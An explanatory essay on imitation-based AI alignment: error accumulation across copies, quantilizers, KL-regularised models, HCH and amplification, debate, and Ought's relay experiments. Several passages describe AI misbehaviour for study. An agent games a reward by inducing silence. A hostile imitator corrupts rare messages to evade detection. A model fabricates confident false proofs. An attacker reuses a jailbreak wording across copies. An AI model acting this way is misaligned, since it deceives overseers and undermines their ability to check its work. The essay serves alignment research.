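1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

Even a single million decisions would have a 63% chance of including at least one lapse, if lapses are independent.

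Developers would struggle to find a person known to be this reliable. If they watch someone make n decisions without a lapse, they can be 95% confident only that the lapse rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million decisions without a lapse, or 17 years at the same pace.

The cause of the lapses matters as much as their number. If they are occasion noise, such as a moment of inattention, an imitator that picks the most probable action will not reproduce them. But if the person reliably makes a mistake in a situation that comes up once in a million decisions, that mistake is the most probable action there, and every copy will make it. If all the copies meet the situation at once, for example in a financial panic, they will all fail together.

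Other people often catch a person's lapse before it becomes a catastrophe. Copies of the same person would be much worse at checking one another, since they share the same blind spots.

Unusual situations are also where people may be least trustworthy. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), notes that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, or on inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to think that human values are free of these problems. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, he adds that if people are unsafe in extreme circumstances, imitations of them are too.

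Copying probably makes this worse. Someone who has behaved well in an ordinary job has never been in charge of a million fast workers, so the copies would face a situation that the person's record doesn't cover. An attacker could also put the same request to a copy in thousands of different wordings, resetting its memory each time, which nobody can do to a living person. Once one wording worked, the attacker could use it on every other copy.

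None of this shows that other kinds of AI are safer. Cohen and Hutter consider the risk from imitators small compared with the risk from long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible. Dai's concern also applies to any system whose behaviour depends on human approval.

### A robot that can't copy its teacher

Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* is about an AI's copy of human behaviour. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5%. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

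We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so a robot that tries to resemble the person as closely as possible may choose to fail every time. To see why, we need a measure of how much two patterns of behaviour differ. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that two agents produce outcome x, the divergence from P to Q is

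KL(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero if the two agents behave identically. It is large if P often produces outcomes that are rare under Q, and infinite if P ever produces an outcome that never occurs under Q. Outcomes that P never produces add nothing to the divergence.

With the robot as P and the person as Q, the two options give

- always failing: 1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0
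- always stacking slowly: 1 × ln(1 / 0), which is infinite

Even an occasional slow success makes the divergence infinite, so failing every time scores as the best imitation. Other natural measures also favour constant failure. A robot that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that stacks slowly never does. An observer guessing from one trial whether the person or the robot was acting would always recognise the slow robot, but would sometimes mistake the person for the failing one.

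Reversing the divergence doesn't help. With the person as P and the robot as Q, the sum includes 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0), because the robot never stacks the blocks quickly. The divergence is therefore infinite whatever the robot does instead, so we can't use it to tell which behaviour is better. This is a practical problem because ordinary training by prediction is meant to reduce the divergence in this direction.

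Cohen replied in the forum discussion that a good enough predictor will learn to do as much of what the person does as it can. He added that wanting the robot simply to complete the task amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. His reply works best when the copy can act only in the ways the person can, as in his proposal, where both only press keys.

But a language model can write any sentence an expert can write, even if it can't do the reasoning behind it. If a model imitating a careful mathematician can't find a proof, its closest imitation may be a confident, well-written argument with a false step. The mathematician would have admitted to being stuck, so the model has behaved differently even though its writing looks like the mathematician's.

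### Helping the demonstrator or asking a rater

One of Christiano's responses is to copy a person who already has help from an AI. One AI could handle the robot's basic movements while the person decides where each block goes, and a second AI could learn from those decisions. This removes errors caused by a clumsy hand or a poor remote control. The person's errors of judgment remain, and the person may also trust the assistant when it is wrong. If a wrong suggestion anchors the person's decision, the error becomes part of the demonstration that the next AI copies.

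Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game. A classifier learns to distinguish the human player from an AI player, and the AI learns to fool it. The human sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't do. If the classifier learns that anyone who collects a star is human, the AI may waste time trying to collect stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise match the human's score. Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars and the developers retrain the classifier. In harder tasks, an AI assistant could help the human play in a way the AI can copy.

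He also notes that the underlying method reproduces every quirk of the expert that the classifier can measure. Collecting stars is a harmless habit, but the method can't distinguish it from a useful skill or a mistake.

Christiano's other response is to have a person rate the robot's actions and train the robot to maximise the rating. A rater would prefer slow stacking to a collapsed pile, which solves the original problem. But the robot's behaviour now depends on the rater's judgement, and maximising the rating tends to lead to actions that the rater mistakenly rates highly.

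Suppose a system proposes 100 plans, and both their true quality and the rater's error follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-rated plan will score about 3.5 above the mean, but only about 1.8 of that will be real quality, and the rest will be rating error. Averaging several independent ratings would reduce this error, but it wouldn't correct a preference that all the raters share, such as favouring confident language. Maximising the rating also removes the guarantee that the AI will do only what the person would do.

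### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" is a compromise between copying and maximising. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, described it in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of possible actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, while at q = 1 the quantilizer copies the person.

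Let D(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm from each action that the ranking fails to take into account, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up all the actions gives

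expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the person

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, one of which would do 50 units of harm. The person's expected harm is 0.5. If the harmful plan ranks in the top ten, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it a tenth of the time, for an expected harm of 5, ten times the person's. If it ranks lower, the quantilizer never picks it. If it ranks first, a maximiser picks it every time and does 50 units of harm.

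The guarantee is only as good as the human behaviour it is based on. If the person has a dangerous lapse once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may have one in every 10,000. Over a billion decisions, that could mean 100,000 lapses instead of 1,000.

Common errors are a bigger problem. Suppose 30% of the person's plans contain the same mistake, and the ranking favours it. Every plan in the top 10% may then contain the mistake, and the bound doesn't prevent this, because ten times 30% is more than 100%. *When to use quantilization* says a teacher may forget to penalise some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This is hard to guarantee, because a teacher who knew about these mistakes would probably stop making them.

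The bound also applies to only a single choice. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes three choices in a row, a harmful sequence of three actions can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was for the person. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens if the ranking overlooks benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of a person's plans each do 1,000 units of overlooked good and the other half each do 1,000 units of overlooked harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful half ranks higher, a 0.5-quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. If overlooked effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact copying has any guarantee.

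Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three games. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

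A developer could approximate a quantilizer by asking a language model for N plans that a good person might write and keeping the best one. This makes any plan at most N times as likely as in a single attempt, so N plays the role of 1/q. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the model might write as someone who only believes they are good or, with many attempts, even as a deceptive AI posing as a person. More attempts give better plans but also raise the chance of picking an unusual and possibly dangerous one. A reader of that post replied that quantilizers should be compared with maximisers, since nobody expects a quantilizer to be safer than the model it draws from. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

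### Staying close to a learned copy

Developers of leading language models make a related compromise by penalising a model for its KL divergence from a base policy that predicts human text. Cohen and colleagues show that a model can stay close to such a base policy without staying close to the people that policy imitates.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the predictive model gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that takes the action with the same probability has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

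The gap is widest in new situations. If an event has never happened, the rule "act like the person until this event happens, then stay silent" fits all the data as well as "act like the person" does. An ideal predictor gives simpler rules more weight, but if the extra condition takes only 20 bits of code, the longer rule still gets about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the weight of the original. An agent could then switch to permanent silence after the event, and its total KL divergence from the predictor would be about 14 nats, however long it stayed silent. More training data would help very little, because some simple events will always be new.

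Cohen and colleagues tested part of this theory with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a total KL budget of 20 for the conversation and used much of it early to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the agent collected a steady reward. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time.

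Even with a budget of 10, the agent used most of it trying to bring about silence. A budget of 10 corresponds to behaviour the model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model. The experiment used a much weaker model than today's best and did not test every step of the theory.

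They instead propose a more cautious copy, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give action A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and give action B the rest, the copy uses 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person for help. If one of the models is correct, the copy never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so an agent that stays close to the copy also stays close to the person.

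Nobody yet knows how to build this copy efficiently, and it would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer. It also protects only against actions the person would never take. If the person lapses once in a million decisions, the correct model includes that lapse, and the cautious copy may too.

### Whose behaviour?

Suppose a developer chose one of the federal judges interviewed in 1979 to copy, and a court system used the copies for every case. Sentences would no longer depend on which judge was available, but every defendant would face that judge's severity and views on punishment. With no other judges for comparison, people might not notice that the sentences reflected one person's views.

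The choice also fixes the copy's views at one point in time. Cohen's forum proposal would stop the copy from learning once the developers are satisfied with it. A copy of a judge from 1979 would keep applying the judge's views from that year, even if the judge later regretted them.

Defenders can reply that preventing extinction doesn't require an especially wise person, because almost anyone would refuse to cause it. In the forum discussion, Cohen similarly argues that moderate errors in copying human values are tolerable, because a copy would have to be extremely inaccurate to care nothing for human life, whereas a small error in the reward can lead a system that maximises rewards to cause great harm. He also expects the operators to stay in control and to give the copies tasks that people could do.

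This is a good reply if the copies have limited power and the main danger is an AI that is indifferent to people. It is less convincing if the copies set policy for a whole society, because people who all reject extinction still disagree about much else. A critic in the same discussion adds that a safe copy has to capture human values accurately, while a dangerous reward maximiser needs only a rough idea of them, so the dangerous system might be built first. The copy may also waste effort on a person's irrelevant quirks and biases.

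One person is at least easier to study than a crowd. Developers can measure that person's occasion noise and look for stable habits they want to correct, which they can't do with millions of anonymous writers.

Cohen's own proposal was for an AI to learn to imitate how a group of people, living in a house with a computer, respond to whatever appears on it. The members could stop one another from doing something foolish before anyone entered a response.

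Training on separate people doesn't provide this check. Suppose one candidate in ten would abuse power given the chance. If developers copy one candidate at random, they have a 10% chance of choosing the abuser. If they train a model on all ten and sample its actions, it abuses its power at about one opportunity in ten, so after 100 opportunities it has almost certainly done so at least once. Always choosing the most probable action would remove this risk, provided that enough of the other nine would act the same way as each other.

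## What happens to one person's errors when many copies work together?

A copy of one person can do little that the person couldn't do alone. Two related proposals, HCH and amplification, try to do more by dividing a hard question among many copies. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that tested the idea with people, describes the basic step. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can give up to 100 smaller tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. If each copy can call on 100 more copies, and so on, the copies form a tree.

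Suppose Elena has to advise a town on whether to build a flood wall that costs $40 million and lasts 50 years. She can't work this out in 15 minutes, so she divides it up.

1. She asks one copy how many serious floods to expect in 50 years, a second how much damage each would do, and a third how much residents would mind losing their view of the river.
2. The first copy sees only its own question. It asks further copies to read the river records and look for trends, combines their findings, and answers five.
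3. The second copy gets estimates for houses, shops and roads from three more copies, adds them up, and answers $12 million per flood.
4. The third copy can answer without help and reports that the view matters little.
5. Elena multiplies 5 by $12 million, gets $60 million, and recommends the wall.

But Elena has a habit of not asking whether a remedy always works, and everyone in the tree is a copy of her, so nobody asks whether a flood could flow over the wall. Two of the five floods would, so the wall would prevent only $36 million of damage, which is less than it costs.

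HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal version of such a tree, with perfect copies and no limit on its depth. Nobody can build it. Amplification is a way to approximate it by training:

1. Train an AI to imitate how Elena answers short questions.
2. Let Elena answer harder questions with the help of many copies of that AI.
3. Train a second AI to give, on its own, the answers that Elena and her helpers gave together.
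4. Give Elena the second AI as her helper, and repeat.

With each round, a single answer from the AI replaces the work of a deeper tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this as building a training signal for difficult problems from solutions to easier ones, and tests it on algorithmic tasks. Christiano and Amodei expected only later versions to include feedback from real people.

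### Why a tree might replace long reflection

An earlier proposal relied on one person thinking for a very long time. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defined an AI's goal by what a simulated person would eventually decide, given practically unlimited time and computing power. The AI would only have to reason about the simulation's likely result, not run it. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

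In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a forum discussion of the proposal, one reader imagined being locked up for life to answer a single moral question, and suggested that the prisoner might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power could create pleasant surroundings and company, but conceded that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, people who realised that they existed only in a hypothetical situation might start to care more about hypothetical people. The reader answered that early choices about the surroundings would influence later ones, so the final answer could depend on small accidents at the start. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the main task, working out how to extrapolate someone's values, to the simulated people.

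A tree of copies avoids the long confinement because each copy works for only 15 minutes, which is too short a time to grow bitter. With three levels of assistants below her, Elena has about a million copies, whose shifts add up to some 126 working years. Short shifts also suit machine learning, because developers can record thousands of people working for 15 minutes but can't record many people thinking for ten years.

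The harder question is whether many short shifts can achieve what a long one would. Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* makes the case using a slightly different set-up, in which the person has a few days and an oracle. Let J be the function that gives the oracle's answer to any question, and R[J] the function that gives the person's answers after a few days with that oracle. J is the person's considered judgment if

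J = R[J]

More reflection of the same kind then leaves the answers unchanged. Chess shows how powerful this could be. The person checks whether White can win from some position by listing White's legal moves and asking the oracle about the position after each one. The oracle answers by the same procedure, and so on down to checkmate. A weak player who follows the rules carefully would get every answer right. Most questions don't divide up so neatly, but Christiano expects the person to benefit from considering every option, asking which method to use, and passing on intermediate results in long calculations.

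Christiano also gives reasons for doubt. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. He hopes that adults with a few days are above the threshold for this process to work. Elena's mistake about the wall is a milder case of the same problem, since the members of a tree can answer only the questions they think to ask.

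The equation can also have more than one solution. If Elena responds to a question by asking the oracle the same question and repeating the reply, any answer satisfies it. In the worst case, an answer might persuade everyone who reads it to give the same answer, and so spread through the tree. Christiano considers this unlikely. If careful checking couldn't prevent it, he would allow only questions that can't lead back to themselves.

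### A hundred steps

Suppose a question takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a copy gets each step wrong 2% of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance of a correct final answer is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

We can improve this by having three copies do every step and taking the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 89%.

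This assumes that copies make mistakes independently. For copies of the same person, that is true only of mistakes caused by occasion noise, such as a moment of inattention. Suppose instead that half of the 2% is stable, so that every copy makes the same mistake on 1% of steps, and the remaining errors are random. However many copies vote, the final answer can be right only if none of the 100 steps is one that every copy gets wrong. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

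| Share of the errors that every copy repeats | One copy per step | Majority of three | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 89% | 100% |
| A tenth | 13% | 74% | 82% |
| Half | 13% | 36% | 37% |
| All | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Elena's stable errors include her own pattern and level noise and any bias she shares with other people, and they all have the same effect inside her tree. Running the whole tree again doesn't help either, because a question that falls in one of her blind spots will do so every time. Even with unlimited voting, a 90% chance of success over 100 steps requires that her stable errors affect no more than about one step in 950.

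Assuming that half the errors are stable may be optimistic. In the sentencing study by Clancy and colleagues, most of the noise came from stable differences between judges. But those differences included opinions as well as mistakes, so the stable share could be quite different for, say, a mathematician's slips.

A single error doesn't always ruin the result. If 100 copies each estimate the length of one part of a project and Elena adds up the estimates, much of the random error cancels. With a standard deviation of 4 hours per part, the total has a standard deviation of only 40 hours. But stable errors add up in full. A hundred copies of Boris, whose estimates were each 7 hours too high, would overestimate the project by 700 hours.

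### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that combining copies makes them more capable but less reliable. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a system that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a result depends on ten of its decisions, the failure rate is 9.6%. If a further result depends on ten of those results, the failure rate rises to 63%.

Christiano's remedy is called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. To be cautious, he treats a copy that fails as hostile rather than merely mistaken.

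If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, two or more fail only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one fails about 3% of the time, so the group's failure rate depends mostly on how the other two handle its bad proposal. If they can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad one wins a third of the time, and the group's failure rate is about 1%, the same as a single copy's. If they judge better and the bad proposal wins only a tenth of the time, the rate falls to about 0.32%.

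That is still not enough to offset combining ten decisions, which raises the error rate to 3.2%. A second round of voting among three such groups lowers the 0.32% to about 0.1%, and combining ten of those decisions returns it to 1%. At this level of judgment, the tree needs nine copies for every decision just to stay as reliable as it was.

The scheme depends on several assumptions, most of which Christiano points out himself:

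- The sound copies have to be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%.
- The copies have to be about equally able. A much cleverer hostile copy could win the argument against two honest ones.
- In a long plan, the copies need a shared understanding of what they are doing, so that the others can carry on if one fails.
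- Discussion takes time that the copies could have spent thinking about the problem.

The scheme also assumes that a copy has a small chance of failing on any given question. A reader pointed out that it makes errors more likely on questions where a copy usually fails, just as a majority vote does among experts who are usually wrong. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He also accepts that the reliability of the person and of the training method limits what any of this can achieve.

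Checking helps if it removes more errors than it introduces. Christiano's intuition is that careful people would remove errors faster than they introduce them. That seems plausible for Elena's arithmetic slips, but less plausible for the missing question about the height of the floods, since another copy of Elena would find nothing wrong.

Training on ratings instead of demonstrations would make random failures less serious. If an overseer wrongly approves a bad action 1% of the time, the action's average reward rises by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the AI should still learn to avoid it. But if the overseer approves a certain kind of bad action every time, the AI learns to take it.

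### Almost perfect copies

So far the copies have been exact, and the only errors have been Elena's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accepts that an exact copy of a decent person would be as trustworthy as the person. He doubts that the same is true of a slightly inexact copy.

Yudkowsky thinks the safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. He would feel fairly safe with a copy that behaved just like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points. But if we knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human being, it might do any harm that people can't detect.

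He illustrates how hard such harm would be to detect. Suppose a huge tree sends a quadrillion messages, and a hostile AI imitating the people in it can corrupt the final answer by changing a billion of them. It then needs to depart from the people's behaviour in only one message in a million. An honest imitator would give each real message a slightly higher probability, by about one part in a million. After a million comparisons with real people, the evidence would favour the honest imitator by a factor of only 1 / 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 2.7. Reaching odds of a thousand to one would take about seven million comparisons, each requiring a day of somebody's thinking.

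The calculation for random errors doesn't apply to a hostile imitator, which would choose to make its errors in the messages that matter most. Adding more of its copies to a vote wouldn't help.

Christiano guessed that a clever method could expose each bad imitator with only a small, fixed number of comparisons. More importantly, he agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his plan doesn't require it. The copies can make plenty of mistakes, as long as none of them is working towards a harmful end. To ensure this, a stronger system would inspect the reasoning of a weaker one, and other methods would search for situations in which the weaker one might behave badly. Christiano considered both problems hard, and he would largely give up hope for the approach if either inspection or reliability proved impossible.

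This reply concerns hostile copies and leaves out honest mistakes, which Christiano hopes will make the tree less useful but not dangerous. That hope is reasonable if the tree is writing software that someone will test, but less so if a government acts on its advice straight away.

Yudkowsky also objected that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. If thousands of kind people each carry out a few steps of a computer program, they may all be unaware of what the program does, so their kindness has no effect on it. He doubted that people who can learn algebra in a day could work together through notes to invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were running a program they didn't understand. Christiano thought they could probably do things this difficult, and suggested settling the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.

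### What happened when people tried it

Ought ran some of the first such experiments. From September to November 2018, it had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code of earlier players and add something useful. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the players started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

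Many relays probably failed because too few people joined them. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 of the 40 relays had more than five players. But the longest relay had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total, and it still failed. One line of the code was wrong, and the error remained until the end because nobody could understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes.

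The time limit gave all of these people the same weakness, so the bug survived even though they didn't share one person's blind spots. A tree of short shifts can therefore preserve an error that almost any of the people in it would have found if given an afternoon.

One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending all ten minutes reading them. They made the most progress when someone had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Participants also began to label their notes and mark what others could skip, so practice might have improved the results. Goldhaber and Evans didn't compare relays with solo work under controlled conditions, and they draw no firm conclusion about whether dividing up problems can work.

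A later experiment came closer to a tree. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge claims about film reviews they hadn't read. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The experimenters accepted a claim only if every step passed.

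Without any argument, the judges did no better than chance. With arguments of about four steps, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and under another reasonable rule, accuracy was 59%. Accuracy was 65% with simpler arguments that contained only a claim and quotations, and the experiment couldn't show that the extra level helped.

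The judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, which is what we'd expect if each argument had about four steps and each step independently passed 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument of 100 sound steps would almost never pass. Poor claims and poorly built arguments caused some of the failures, so the judges were probably right more than 81% of the time.

The judges' errors were both random and systematic. Estimates for the same step varied widely, and the average was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. Averaging more judges' estimates would have reduced the scatter but not the tendency to believe the claims. Ought got fewer false positives by giving more weight to the most sceptical judges.

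Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under one of the rules. In eight cases, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is the same type of mistake as Elena's. Splitting up the argument caused other errors. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations from its review described the characters as "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. Any number of judges who saw only the quotations would have had good reason to believe the claim.

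The experiment was small, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments. Some judges had seen other steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded their judgments when they reported that this had influenced them.

Dividing up a task can help even when errors accumulate. The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on nested arithmetic. When it worked in steps, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Today's models are far better at arithmetic, so they can take many more steps before accumulated errors reduce their accuracy as much.

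### A judge who makes mistakes

In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. With ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could in theory settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This result assumes that the judge makes the final check correctly.

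Suppose an honest debater presents a sound argument with 100 steps. The opponent may challenge one step, and the judge checks only that one. If the judge errs at random 2% of the time, the honest debater wins 98% of the time, compared with 13% in a tree where every step had to pass. A majority vote of three judges would raise the 98% to 99.9%.

Stable errors are much more harmful. If each step has a 1% chance of being one the judge always wrongly rejects, a 100-step argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one. An opponent who knows the judge's habits will challenge that step and win. Against such an opponent, the honest debater can win at most 37% of the time, which is also the limit for the tree. An AI that has trained on thousands of debates before the same judge could well learn these habits, because exploiting them wins debates. It can't exploit random lapses this way because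 they are unpredictable.

Choosing the judge at random after the challenge would make this tactic less effective, but only if the judges have different blind spots.

### Copies, other people and outside checks

The same applies to trees. Suppose three different people, rather than three copies of Elena, vote on every step. Each still errs on 2% of the steps, but all three make the same mistake on only 0.5%, and their other errors are independent. The chance of getting 100 steps right is then about 57%, compared with 36% for the copies. If the three people shared no errors, it would be 89%.

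Replacing Elena with copies of several AI models may help less than this suggests. Kohli's panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

Other people are also less suitable for questions of value. If the aim is to find out what Elena would want after careful thought, a colleague who outvotes her because they care more about the river view isn't correcting an error. If different people handle different parts of the tree, the final answer may rest on a mixture of values that none of them holds. It's better to bring in other people for questions of fact, but asking several copies of Elena makes more sense for questions of value, because it removes her occasion noise and keeps her views.

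An outside check, where one exists, works better than either. Suppose that in a largely mathematical problem, a computer can verify 80 of the 100 steps, and the copies redo any step that fails until it passes. If Elena's copies vote in threes on the other 20, and half of their errors are stable, the chance of success rises from 36% to 81%. This assumes that the copies can eventually correct every step that fails, which may require help from someone else.

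Checking only the final answer is less useful. Project Euler tells players whether their number is right, so a tree with only random errors could keep trying. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 76% chance of at least one success. But if one of the steps is a blind spot, every attempt fails. The check then shows that there is an error but not where it is, as happened to the 41 programmers with the one-line bug.

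The copies in Elena's tree could check the flood count against the river records and have a computer redo the multiplication, but they couldn't look up how much the view ought to matter. They would still recommend the wall unless someone other than Elena suggested asking how high the floods would be.
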